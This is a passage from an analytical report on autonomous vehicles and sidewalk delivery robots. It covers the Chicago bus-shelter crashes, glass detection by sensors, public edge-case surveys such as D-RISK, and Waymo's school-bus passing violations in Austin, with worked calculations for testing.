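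Crash rates also leave out other kinds of harm. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that Waymo's cars had disrupted emergency services and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, though they probably reduce many of the risks that human drivers cause. The car that blocked the fire truck in San Francisco would not have raised Waymo's crash rate, even if the delay had led to a death.

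The number of incidents can rise even as the rate falls. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles. InsideEVs reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. If a fleet of that size entered closed freeway lanes at the same rate per car as Waymo's fleet did in October and early November 2026, there would be about 49 entries in 40 days, or more than one a day.

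## How the problem differs for delivery robots on sidewalks

A sidewalk delivery robot is much lighter and slower than a robotaxi, so its mistakes are less likely to kill anyone. But it works in a narrow space among pedestrians, with fewer rules and poorer maps. Stopping, which is often the safest thing for a car to do, can cause harm on a sidewalk.

### Fewer rules and less room

On roads, software can use lane lines to predict where a car will probably go next, and signs and signals to determine who goes first. Sidewalks have no lanes and few formal rules. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues, 2024) notes that people in such places rely on social norms to signal their intentions and anticipate what others will do. *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025), which used a delivery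 robot's sensors to record pedestrians, found that people walk steadily and directly on wide, uncrowded sidewalks but hesitate and vary their paths on narrow, crowded ones. Pedestrians are therefore harder to predict in places where a robot has less room to avoid them.

Sidewalks are also mapped less well than roads. Anat Caspi, who directs a centre for accessible technology at the University of Washington, said in FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot* that cities need data about their walkways but lack the resources to collect it. In the summer of 2026, Hoboken, New Jersey, planned to use robots to record its sidewalks and curb cuts, according to the NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center. The surface matters more for robots than for cars, because a raised slab that a car would roll over can stop a small wheel. Streetsblog's *'Pedestrian Delivery Robots' Have a Lot of the Same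 Challenges As … Pedestrians* (2022) lists broken pavement and speeding drivers among the problems that robots share with people on foot.

The main advantage of sidewalk robots is their low speed. Coco Robotics, which operates delivery robots in several American cities, gives their top speed as about 5 mph. A robot that takes half a second to react and then brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, can stop from that speed in about 2.4 metres. If it weighs 100 kg, it has about one five-hundredth of the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 25 mph. But the law does not always require such low speeds. According to *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), Pennsylvania defines delivery robots as pedestrians and allows them to weigh 500 pounds unloaded and travel at 12 mph. At that speed a robot has nearly six times as much kinetic energy as at 5 mph.

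A small robot also has a low viewpoint. The Starship robots that the University of Pittsburgh tested in 2019 were about two feet tall. From that height, a suitcase can hide a child, and a few pairs of legs can hide the edge of the sidewalk.

Delivery robot companies differ in how much of the driving a person does. Yu and colleagues collected the companies' own descriptions of their robots' levels on the standard scale of automation, where Level 2 requires constant human supervision and Level 4 means the software can drive alone within stated limits. They list Kiwibot's robots at Level 2 to 3, Coco's at Level 4 and Starship's at Level 4 to 5. Even a Level 4 robot may have a remote operator who can choose its path, so an apparent software failure may result from a person's decision.

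### Two bus shelters in three days

On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics robot drove through a glass panel of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town neighbourhood. On 24 March, a Coco robot broke the glass of another shelter about two miles away, near North Avenue and Larrabee Street. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records no injuries.

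Reports of the Serve crash differ on how the robot hit the shelter, which affects the diagnosis. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* describes security footage of the robot rolling directly into the side panel. Popular Science, which dates the crash to 23 March, describes the robot travelling almost halfway past the shelter, then suddenly veering towards it. If the robot drove straight on, it may simply have failed to detect the glass, but if it veered, engineers also need to find out why.

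In *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), an article republished by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory, Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at the same time and that the glass was hard to see in the robot's own video. Serve uses several sensors so that when one misses something, the others usually catch it.

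Adding sensors helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three sensors misses a pane of glass on 1 approach in 100. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it on 1 approach in a million. If the same clean glass in the same dull light causes all three to fail, they will miss it together on 1 approach in 100, and the extra sensors add no protection.

Carl Hansen, a vice president at Coco, said his company's crash happened because dull weather made the glass hard for the sensors to detect and a remote operator chose to steer through the shelter to avoid one of its posts. He also said that the crash "was not a sensor malfunction". In SOTIF terms, these statements are compatible because a sensor can work as built and still be unable to detect glass. If the glass was also hard to see in the robot's video, the operator was a poor safeguard against this weakness.

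Less than two weeks earlier, Coco had announced a new positioning system, trained partly on images from players of the game Pokémon Go. Popular Science reports that some people on social media blamed the system for the crash, but Coco said the cause had nothing to do with the robot's location.

Vijay Kumar, Penn's dean of engineering, suspects that the light and the reflections from the glass had changed, though he calls the cause "hard to know". Dirt and snow make a shelter's glass easier to detect in winter, and a rainstorm can wash it clean. Serve had launched in Chicago in September 2025, so its robots were in their first spring there. Coco's robots had been in the city since late 2024, so the season is a weaker explanation in their case. Both crashes happened under cloudy skies at about 35°F. Clean glass is a plausible but unconfirmed cause, since the explanations come from the companies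 and from a scientist who did not examine the robots.

### How clean glass defeats lidar and cameras

Lidar and other light-based depth sensors detect a surface only when some of the light they send out comes back from it. A brick wall scatters light in every direction, so some returns from every point, but clean glass scatters almost none. Most of the light either passes through the glass and returns from whatever is behind it, or bounces away as it would from a mirror. An ordinary camera's image also shows mainly what is behind the glass, and only the frame, dirt, stickers and reflections reveal the glass itself.

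Hopkins, Murali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*, used the small amount of light that does come back. Where a ray from the sensor hits the glass at a right angle, it returns and produces a small bright spot surrounded by empty space. Their method combines this spot with sound, which does not pass through glass as light does:

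1. An ultrasonic sensor measures the distance to whatever is in front, up to 5 metres away.
2. The software deletes everything that the depth camera measures as farther away than that, which removes objects behind the glass.
3. It looks for a round bright spot with an empty ring around it, and can require the spot to appear in several images in a row.
4. It fills the surrounding empty region with the spot's distance, so the glass appears on the robot's map as a solid surface.

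The group carried a small drone towards a single pane of glass and measured recall (the share of the glass that the method found) and precision (the share of its detections that were correct).

| Approach to the pane | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on, nothing behind the glass | 96% | 92.3% |
| At 5 degrees, nothing behind | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| Head-on, objects behind | 79.6% | 92.1% |
| At 5 degrees, objects behind | 41.3% | 100% |

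When objects were behind the glass, recall in the head-on test fell to 65.7% without sound. Sound made no difference to recall in the angled test, apparently because the bright spot was not in front of the objects.

The glass of a bus shelter would be harder to detect. The depth camera's field of view is 56 degrees wide, so if a pane is turned more than 28 degrees from head-on, no ray hits it at a right angle and no spot appears. A robot driving along a sidewalk meets the end panel of a shelter almost head-on but passes the long rear panel side-on. If it turns towards that panel, the spot may appear only when the robot is already close. Stickers on the glass and objects within about 10 cm of it also prevented the spot from forming, and shelters have advertisements and people leaning on the panels. On an office floor with glass on all sides, the method's recall was only 50.4%.

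Hopkins and colleagues tested their method only indoors, with a 280-gram drone. They ran it twice a second to save computing power, and at that rate a delivery robot moving at 5 mph would travel about 1.1 metres between measurements. The robot could run the method more often because it can carry a larger computer and battery than the drone. It could also carry other sensors, such as PanoRadar, a radio-based sensor that Penn Engineering says can detect glass and work through fog.

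Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters, and Coco told its operators never to drive through one. These measures are sensible because shelters stay in the same place and a company can map them. Slowing down also makes a collision less severe, since halving a robot's speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. But neither measure helps the robots detect glass, and a map of bus shelters doesn't include a shop's open glass door.

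### Police tape, a goat and a curb ramp

In September 2022, a video of a delivery robot driving past police tape and through a crime scene spread widely online. Police tape is too light to stop a robot, and people stay behind it only because they know what it means. Even a robot that detects the tape perfectly has no reason to stop unless a developer has included tape in its training data or rules. The cones that close a freeway lane pose the same problem. The video alone doesn't show whether software or a remote operator directed the robot into the scene, and each would need a different fix.

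Lichtenberg (2025), in *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares*, reported a conference talk in which MJ Burk Chun, a co-founder of Serve, said that one of the company's robots in Los Angeles froze in front of a pet baby goat. Its software could identify a pedestrian, but its training had not prepared it for a goat. The robot could get past without a "goat" category if it detected that something was in the way, allowed for the possibility that it would move, and went around if there was space. Burk Chun's account is a company anecdote without technical details, but it fits the object-level cases that Breitenstein and colleagues describe. Freezing was a reasonable response because, as far as her account shows, it delayed a meal but harmed nobody.

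The same response caused trouble in Pittsburgh in 2019. A University of Pittsburgh student who uses a wheelchair said that a Starship robot had trapped her on a curb ramp, the short slope that lets wheels pass between the sidewalk and the street. The university paused its testing of the robots. FreightWaves reports that the robots apparently waited on the ramp before crossing. Starship said they were supposed to wait behind it and blamed a mapping error at that intersection.

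Neither account suggests that the robot failed to detect the student. Its sensors may have worked correctly, and it may have waited at exactly the location marked on its map. But it stopped on the ramp she needed to reach the sidewalk. A blocked ramp can leave a wheelchair user who is coming off the street in the path of traffic.

Caspi said of the case that engineers are "pretty good at avoiding collisions" but not at teaching robots how to behave around people. This robot would have passed a test that counted only collisions. Developers therefore have to specify where a robot may stop as well as when, and rule out ramps, doorways and narrow gaps. This is hard because a robot often stops when its software cannot reliably interpret its surroundings, and the software may then also be unable to determine whether the robot is on a ramp.

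Several robots can block a sidewalk together even if each one works normally, so testing one robot at a time would not reveal the problem. At the end of August 2026, a group of Coco robots filled part of a Chicago sidewalk as they left their station for the day. Coco said in ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) that an error had caused several of them to reroute at the same time.

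### What 117 videos show

Commercial robots operate outside researchers' control, as *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) points out, so outsiders have few chances to study their failures systematically. Yu and colleagues turned to videos that people had posted on TikTok. In November 2022 they searched for "delivery robot" together with the words "lost" or "why", and repeated the search with the names of particular robots. This produced 612 videos. They removed duplicates, advertisements, staged scenes and other unsuitable material, which left 117 videos with 2,067 usable comments. In 89 of the videos, poor communication between the robot and the people around it caused confusion or a worse problem. The researchers sorted these into five types of situation:

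- The robot cannot continue because of an obstacle, a slope or a button it cannot press.
- It stops or turns for no visible reason.
- It waits at an intersection, and nobody can tell whether it is about to cross.
- It meets people where there is little space to pass.
- It breaks a rule or convention, such as by crossing police tape or entering a marching band.

These problems often changed how other people moved. At one intersection, three out of five drivers stopped for a robot that gave no sign that it was about to cross. In another video, a woman on a mobility scooter had to find a way around a robot, while a man stepped off the sidewalk. The collection includes 20 cases of people changing their path for a robot and 8 of people stopping for one. Such cases are easy to overlook because people prevent the collision, leaving no incident to report.

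The videos also show 14 robots that could not continue on their own, and passers-by helped 13 of them. This 93% rate may not hold for stuck robots in general, because nine of the 13 helpers were the people filming, who were already interested in the robot, and a robot that nobody noticed would not appear in the collection. The words "lost" and "why" also favour videos of robots in trouble. The study is therefore good evidence of what kinds of failure occur on sidewalks, but not of how often they occur.

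In *Robots Among Us*, observers at two locations found that the robots stopped often and that people were generally confused by the robots' movements and walked around them.

### Little evidence from disabled pedestrians

Disabled pedestrians, the people most affected by a blocked sidewalk, are largely missing from this research. No field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed them as they met delivery robots. For *Wheelchair pedestrians assert participation and normality but compensate more for mobility barriers* (2026), Boess, Hiemstra-van Mastrigt and colleagues accompanied wheelchair users in the Netherlands, but they studied mobility barriers in general.

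For *Co-design Accessible Public Robots*, researchers brought together people with mobility disabilities and engineers who develop robots. A robot can block the only safe path, according to a summary by Carnegie Mellon University (2024). This older research can identify risks but does not measure how often they occur on the street.

Starship and the British charity Guide Dogs ran a live trial in Milton Keynes, described in Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies, Guide Dogs pilot project findings announced* (2018). Guide dogs met robots from the front, from behind and at a road crossing. All the dogs stayed calm, and most stopped before the robot reached them. But if the robot also stops and the pavement is narrow, neither can get past. Living Streets, a British pedestrian charity that wants robots off the pavement, warns of this kind of blockage. It also claims that guide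 dogs and white canes cannot reliably detect the robots, which is hard to reconcile with how the dogs behaved in the trial.

In a British survey of 1,200 blind and partially sighted people, 92% said they had to walk in the road to avoid cars, bicycles and e-scooters on the pavement (Huseyin, 2025, *RNIB calls for action on pavement obstructions*). The figure does not cover robots, but a stationary robot can force the same detour.

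### One crash in a million miles

After the shelter crash, Coco said that one of its robots had collided with "a structure like this" for the first time in more than a million miles of deliveries. That may well be true, but it covers only one narrow kind of accident. It is also weak evidence about Chicago, where Coco and Serve together drove nearly 30,000 miles on sidewalks in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review. Coco's driving there that year therefore made up less than 3% of its million miles.

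At one crash per million miles, robots driving 30,000 miles a year would break a shelter about once every 33 years, but Chicago had two broken in three days. The fleets had grown since 2025, and any city chosen because it had two crashes will show a high rate. Even so, the two crashes suggest that the average for all of Coco's cities is a poor guide to the risk around clean glass in Chicago. The number of glass shelters that robots pass safely for each one they hit would be more useful, but only the companies could calculate it.

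Serve similarly claimed in CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* that its robots had completed hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 "without a single serious incident". But a Chicago man said he had tripped over a Serve robot the previous autumn and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve replied that he had walked away with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him. The company's safety record therefore depends partly on how it defines "serious".

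Outsiders can check much more about robotaxis than about sidewalk robots. Robotaxi operators must report crashes to NHTSA and file a recall when they find a safety defect. This is how the public learned the dates of Waymo's 13 entries into closed lanes and ramps in the spring of 2026. These duties apply to motor vehicles, which federal law defines as vehicles made mainly for public streets and roads, so a robot built for sidewalks probably falls outside them. The blog Failure First states that no federal standard covers the safety, speed, weight or accessibility of sidewalk robots, and that most places have no specific rules for them. The blog is not authoritative, but its account is consistent with how Chicago handles the robots.

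In Chicago, two city departments run a pilot programme and license the companies, according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. The companies reported a handful of incidents to the city for 2025, and the records are detailed enough to include a Coco robot recovered from a canal and three Serve robots that someone had flipped over. However, the public explanations of the shelter crashes came from company statements to the press that contain no sensor data, no dated account of the repair and no estimate of how many other robots had the same weakness.

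A requirement to report collisions would also miss many sidewalk problems. The robot in the curb ramp and the one that crossed the police tape hit nobody. To learn how often such incidents happen, a city would have to require reports of blocked ramps, long stops and requests for remote help, or collect them from residents. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reported in December that Serve had expanded to three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents. The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts.

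## What examples from the public add to validation

Passers-by, passengers and other drivers see failures that companies don't have to report. Over a lifetime of travel, they also see strange events that no test vehicle has recorded. A single account can show that a situation is possible, which is enough for a tester to add it to a list, but not how often it happens or how much the list is still missing. The account makes vehicles safer only after engineers have built a test from it, fixed whatever the test exposes and checked the fix on the road.

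### 411 stories from Britain

D-RISK, a £3 million project backed by the British innovation agency Innovate UK, set out to build a library of edge cases from traffic cameras, accident reports and the public. Its partners included the software company dRISK.ai, the simulation company Claytex, Imperial College London and DG Cities, a consultancy that ran the research with the public.

DG Cities put a survey online between December 2020 and February 2021, promoted it on social media and received 1,034 usable responses. Only adults could take part, and most needed about five minutes, according to the introductory page, DG Cities' *Welcome to the D-Risk Edge Case Survey*. Respondents could describe an incident by answering four questions:

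- What was the situation, including the road users involved and the weather?
- What did you do?
- What did others do?
- What was the outcome?

Having separate second and third questions helps testers. To rebuild the scene, a tester needs to know what the other road users did, but can leave out the driver's response because the automated car will choose its own.

Members of the public supplied 411 edge cases. About 30% were near misses, which accident records omit. dRISK.ai then used software to interpret the stories and add them to a "knowledge graph", a database that links related situations and also includes cases from cameras and accident reports. Between March and May 2021, DG Cities also held five online focus groups, in which 46 people discussed their own edge cases and their opinions of automated vehicles.

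DG Cities later took a stand to Coventry, York, Wrexham, Leeds, Norwich and Edinburgh, a tour it described in *Excuse me, do you have a moment to tell us about your*. The team deliberately chose places that trials of automated vehicles often leave out, and set up in markets, museums, universities and office lobbies to meet different kinds of people. Many of those who stopped to talk lived in the countryside, and their stories included pheasants, deer and owls, narrow lanes with passing places, farm vehicles and hunting parties.

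Local knowledge is the public's clearest advantage over a test fleet. Someone who crosses a ford in Wales every week can describe how the water rises after rain and where drivers stop to look at the depth marker, even if no developer has ever tested a car there.

D-RISK also claimed that, in trials, its training programme made automated vehicles react to high-risk situations six times more quickly and "with twice the confidence". These are the developer's own figures, and D-RISK did not name the vehicles or give the number of tests or the reaction time before training. Doubled confidence is not clearly an improvement, since a network can be confident when it is wrong.

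### A test made from a lost wheel

In DG Cities' *D-RISK*, one contributor describes driving up a hill when a wheel came off an oncoming car and rolled down towards the contributor, gathering speed. A tester could start by separating what the story contains from what a simulator needs. The ranges and the values in the last column of this table are assumptions.

| Quantity | In the story | Range to test | One concrete test |
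|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | A hill | 3–15% | 8% |
| Speed of the automated car | Missing | 30–100 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Speed of the wheel as it comes off | Missing | 30–100 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Distance from the wheel to the automated car | Missing | 20–200 m | 80 m |
| Path of the wheel | Towards the driver | Anywhere across the lane | At the middle of the car |
| Free space beside the lane | Missing | 0–3 m | 2 m |

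Someone has to fill in four of the six rows before the story's functional scenario becomes a logical one. The published version also leaves out the weather, the driver's response, the outcome, and what happened to the other car, which was now on three wheels and may have been the greater danger.

With the values in the last column, the automated car and the wheel approach each other at 100 km/h and would meet after about 2.8 seconds. On an 8% slope, a rolling wheel gains roughly 0.45 metres per second every second. The wheel's gathering speed, which makes the story frightening, therefore brings the collision forward by less than a tenth of a second. The initial speeds and the distance affect the timing far more, but the story doesn't include them.

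The tester then has to decide what counts as a pass. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops after about 2.5 seconds, with the wheel still 23 metres away. The wheel hits it about 1.5 seconds later at 56 km/h. Without braking, they would have collided at about 105 km/h, so stopping removes about 70% of the collision energy but doesn't prevent the collision. A planner that treats standing still as the safe state would leave the car in the wheel's path.

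Steering would work better if there is room. The car has to move about 1.2 metres sideways to let the wheel pass, which takes 1.1 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. With the half-second reaction, it needs the wheel to be at least 45 metres away at the start. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 74 metres. The tester could turn these distances into a criterion:

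- **At 74 metres or more, with free space:** the car must avoid the wheel without hitting anything else.
- **Between 45 and 74 metres, with free space:** the car should avoid the wheel, although many human drivers would not manage it.
- **Closer than 45 metres, or without free space:** the car must brake hard enough to reduce the impact as far as possible.

Calculation cannot settle whether a collision in the middle band is acceptable, because that depends on the standard a regulator chooses. A collision there would be acceptable if the regulator required only the performance of a careful human driver, but not if it required the best the machine can do. Free space also needs a definition, because width alone does not distinguish an empty pavement from one with a person on it.

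A simulator can run all of this by giving the planner the wheel's exact position, but that doesn't test perception. In a camera image, the wheel starts as part of a car and becomes a separate object in a fraction of a second. The detector might keep including it in the box around the car, or the tracker might treat it as new in every frame and never compute its speed. Simulated images are a weak check for these errors. Innovate UK Business Connect's *DeepSafe*, which describes a later project involving many of the D-RISK partners, states that the synthetic data then available did not resemble real sensor data closely enough to improve perception successfully. A test team could instead roll a real wheel down a closed slope towards a parked car and record whether the sensors and software track it.

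Once the test exists, a tester can replace the wheel with a barrel, a football or a round hay bale. The triggering condition is an uncontrolled object rolling towards the car, so a repair that works only for wheels would make little use of the story.

### Which response people prefer

The public can also help decide what counts as a pass. D-RISK showed survey respondents simulations of three situations, each in two versions. In one version, the vehicle copied a human driver's actions, reconstructed from British traffic-camera data. In the other, automated driving software controlled the vehicle. Respondents did not know which version they were watching, and rated the vehicle from 0 to 10 on several scales. About 300 to 360 people rated the safety of each pair.

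| Situation | Safety, automated | Safety, human | Avoidance, automated | Avoidance, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden stop | 4.78 | 2.24 | 4.44 | 2.26 |
| Overtaking a cyclist | 5.03 | 2.62 | 5.14 | 2.43 |
| Turning right across traffic | 5.68 | 3.20 | 5.48 | 2.97 |

The automated version scored clearly higher than the human driver for safety and for avoiding the hazard in all three cases. Respondents could not tell the two apart. They rated how human the driving looked in the sudden stop at an average of 6.46 for the software and 6.45 for the person.

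Hiding the driver's identity was a good decision, because people who distrust automated cars might otherwise have rated them lower. The comparison is still weaker than it looks from the scores, because each situation has only one human response and D-RISK does not explain how it chose the recordings. If the project picked them because the driver had handled something badly, the software was compared only with poor driving. The automated versions also scored only around the middle of the scale, so respondents judged them safer than the human responses but not very safe.

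The method would be more useful where engineers disagree about the right answer. Testers could show people a car that waits behind a broken-down van and another that crosses the solid line to pass it, or a car that brakes for the rolling wheel and another that steers onto an empty pavement. Their opinions would be evidence of what people will accept, but they can't replace a calculation of what is physically possible. One member of a focus group thought the standard should be zero collisions and zero deaths, but no car can meet that standard if the wheel comes off another vehicle 20 metres away.

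### What people notice and remember

The consultancy DG Cities asked people for unusual stories, which is a sensible way to find rare events. It explained in *Introducing Project D-RISK* that it was looking for "you'll never believe what I once saw" rather than things people always see. The respondents also had a lot of driving experience. If they had driven 7,000 miles a year for 30 years on average, together they had covered about 217 million miles, almost as many as Waymo's robotaxis had driven without a human driver by March 2026.

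But the 411 stories do not record everything that happened in those miles. A person who has seen one lost wheel and forty drivers running red lights will probably write about the wheel. If 20 of the stories involved deer, that would not mean that deer make up 5% of edge cases, or that a car meets one every ten million miles. To estimate a rate, D-RISK would have needed to know how far each person had driven and to collect every incident, including routine ones.

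The larger problem for perception is that people remember what was strange or frightening to them. They are unlikely to mention a child in a yellow raincoat who stood at the kerb and was easy to see. They are more likely to describe a wheel rolling downhill, but a lidar that measures a solid object approaching at 50 km/h may have little trouble detecting it. Public stories are therefore a good source of unusual events but a poor source of ordinary scenes missing from a training set.

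People who answer such surveys also differ from road users as a whole. Two thirds of the D-RISK respondents were men, more than half were between 55 and 74, and children could not take part. DG Cities corrected the opinion results by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented groups, but weighting can't supply the stories that children and more younger women would have told.

These biases matter when someone treats the collection as a representative sample, but they don't make a single story less useful as a lead. Another of DG Cities' examples is an electric wheelchair that suddenly pulled out into the road. A tester can check whether a detector recognises a seated person at that height without knowing how common such incidents are.

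### Estimating what both lists missed

A tester who has two separately collected lists of edge cases can try to estimate how many kinds are missing from both. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch are marked, they conclude that they marked about half the fish in the lake.

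Suppose a developer has a catalogue of 2,000 kinds of edge case, and the public independently supplies 300 kinds. Of these 300, the catalogue already contains 240. The public's list acts as the second catch, and 240 out of 300, or 80%, carry a mark. If the catalogue contains 80% of all kinds, the total is

N ≈ (2,000 × 300) / 240 = 2,500

The two lists together contain 2,060 kinds, so about 440 would remain undiscovered.

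The calculation assumes that kinds of cases in the catalogue are no more likely than others to appear in public stories. That assumption fails if engineers and the public both find memorable cases more easily. The following example has the same three totals, but 5,000 kinds actually exist, of which 2,000 are memorable.

| | Memorable | Unremarkable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds that exist | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
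| In the catalogue | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |
| From the public | 280 | 20 | 300 |
| In both | 238 | 2 | 240 |

The catalogue has 85% of the memorable kinds but only 10% of the others, which makes it 40% complete overall. Nearly everything the public supplies is memorable, so it overlaps heavily with the catalogue and makes the catalogue look 80% complete. The resulting estimate of 2,500 is half the true number.

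Applying the formula to each column separately gives the right answers, 2,000 and 3,000. In practice that would help only a little, because someone would have to decide which kinds are memorable, and the second estimate depends on an overlap of 2. If chance had made the overlap 1 or 3, the estimate for the unremarkable kinds would have been 6,000 or 2,000. A kind that neither people nor engineers ever notice can't appear in any column.

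When two lists share a bias, the estimate is best read as a minimum. Other problems can make it too high. If a team asks the public only for cases that the catalogue lacks, the overlap will be small by design, which raises the estimate. Strict matching also raises it. If an analyst counts a rolling wheel and a tyre lying in the road as different kinds, and similar decisions halve the overlap to 120, the estimate doubles to 5,000.

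This calculation requires the number of the 411 public cases that were already in the library from cameras and accident reports, which D-RISK's report on the survey does not include. DG Cities wrote after the tour that lots of the new cases were "previously uncaptured", which suggests the overlap was not complete, but it gave no count. The library's owners could count the overlap from their own records. Even if the result were only a minimum, it would be more informative than the size of the library.

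### Videos and complaint lines

Video avoids some weaknesses of memory because a researcher can replay a few seconds of traffic and measure when each car slowed down. Barry Brown and colleagues have used recordings that members of the public posted online. *The Trouble with Autopilots* (Brown and Laurier, 2017) examines how drivers made sense of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's self-driving car. *The Halting Problem* (Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen, 2023) focuses on how road users yield to each other in videos of Waymo cars and of Teslas running "Full Self-Driving" software.

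They found that the cars sometimes failed to yield to others and sometimes failed to go when others had yielded to them. The second failure rarely causes a crash. For example, a driver might slow down at a narrow gap to let an automated car through, then give up and go first when the car hasn't moved after a few seconds. The car may have detected the other vehicle perfectly and failed only to recognize that the driver was yielding. A crash database would not include this incident, and the driver would be unlikely to fill in a survey about it.

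Like the TikTok videos of delivery robots, these recordings show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. A video filmed from outside the car also leaves out what the software detected, and it can mislead viewers about the consequences. After a shooting in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026, a widely shared video showed a Waymo car blocking an ambulance. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a police officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving and that, according to emergency officials, the delay did not significantly hinder the response. The obstruction was still worth a test, but the video alone could not establish how much harm it did.

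Cities can collect reports more systematically. Austin has logged 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police officers. Few of these would appear in federal crash data. But the city's list is incomplete. It contains two collisions for 2024, while the Tribune counted up to nearly two dozen in the federal figures for Austin. If the true number was around 20, the city recorded about one in ten.

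A complaint line such as Chicago's 311, which residents use for non-emergency problems, could do the same for sidewalk robots. The number of complaints would be hard to interpret, since it would rise with the number of robots and probably after every widely shared video. But an individual complaint can be very valuable if the operator records the time, the place and what the robot was blocking. The operator can then find the matching sensor recording and learn what the software did.

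### How Austin found its school-bus violations

In Texas, drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. On an undivided road this includes drivers coming the other way. In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it very likely that there had been other such incidents.

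The news led the Austin Independent School District to check recordings from the cameras that every district bus carries. Software picks out possible violations, staff at BusPatrol, a contractor, review them, and the district's police decide whether to send the vehicle's owner a ticket. The district found that Waymo cars had been passing its buses since the school year began in August. None of its bus drivers had reported this, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

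The bus drivers were trained and present, and children's safety was at stake, yet the district received no reports from them. This may be partly because the event was so ordinary. The district had issued more than 7,000 tickets to drivers who passed its buses, so one more car would hardly have stood out. The cameras recorded it because they record passing cars whether or not anyone finds them unusual.

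### A car that stopped and then went

The cars recognised the school buses but tried to get out of their way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, explains that the cars are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. In mid-September 2025 Waymo widely deployed software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. A car would slow or stop for a school bus, calculate that it might be in the bus's way, and drive on while the lights were still flashing.

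Each part of this design is reasonable. A car should stop for a school bus, and it should not block one that is trying to leave. The fault appeared when a change to the prediction method made the second rule override the first. An engineer who tested the new method only for accuracy could easily have missed it. Through its own monitoring, Waymo identified an event on 22 September as the earliest known case.

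Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November that they had now counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's letter (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had a more thorough fix. Waymo had already refused a similar request at a meeting that month, according to the Tribune.

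Waymo installed the repair gradually between 5 and 17 November, so some of the cars in the five violations may still have had the old software. The violations therefore did not prove that the repair had failed, but Waymo was at best premature in telling the district on the first day that the updates were in place. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that by early December Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the repair.

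Waymo linked 12 tickets to the defect, the last from 14 November. The district had counted 19 violations by then or shortly afterwards, some of them from before the faulty software was in wide use. The counts may differ partly because one is of tickets and the other of violations. Some cars may also have passed buses for another reason, which this repair would not have fixed.

### The violations that followed

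In December Waymo collected data on the district's buses. The company told Fox 7 Austin that this covered various light patterns and conditions. This was more useful than a story from the district because engineers could record the actual buses with Waymo's own sensors. Such recordings can teach a network to recognise flashing lights more reliably. They would not fix a planner that recognises the lights and then decides the car is in the way, so their value depends on which of the two faults was causing the remaining violations.

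More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. By then every affected car had the repair. The total reached 24, then 25 by March. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said that about 98% of those ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket, but he told the Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning."

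His comparison is partly unfair, because Waymo owns many cars, which together meet far more buses than one driver does. But it is also partly fair, because the cars share their software, so anything learned from one car should reach all of them. This is the main advantage a fleet has over human drivers.

The district's figures suggest some improvement. Its lawyers put the average at 1.5 violations a week in November. The count then rose by five over the next eight weeks or so, which included the winter holiday, and by only one more between mid-January and early March. These numbers are consistent with both Waymo's statement that its performance had materially improved and the district's complaint that the cars were still breaking the law.

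The violation of 12 January had a different cause from the one in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed it from video in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account:

1. An empty Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
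3. The Waymo car asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed.
5. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed.

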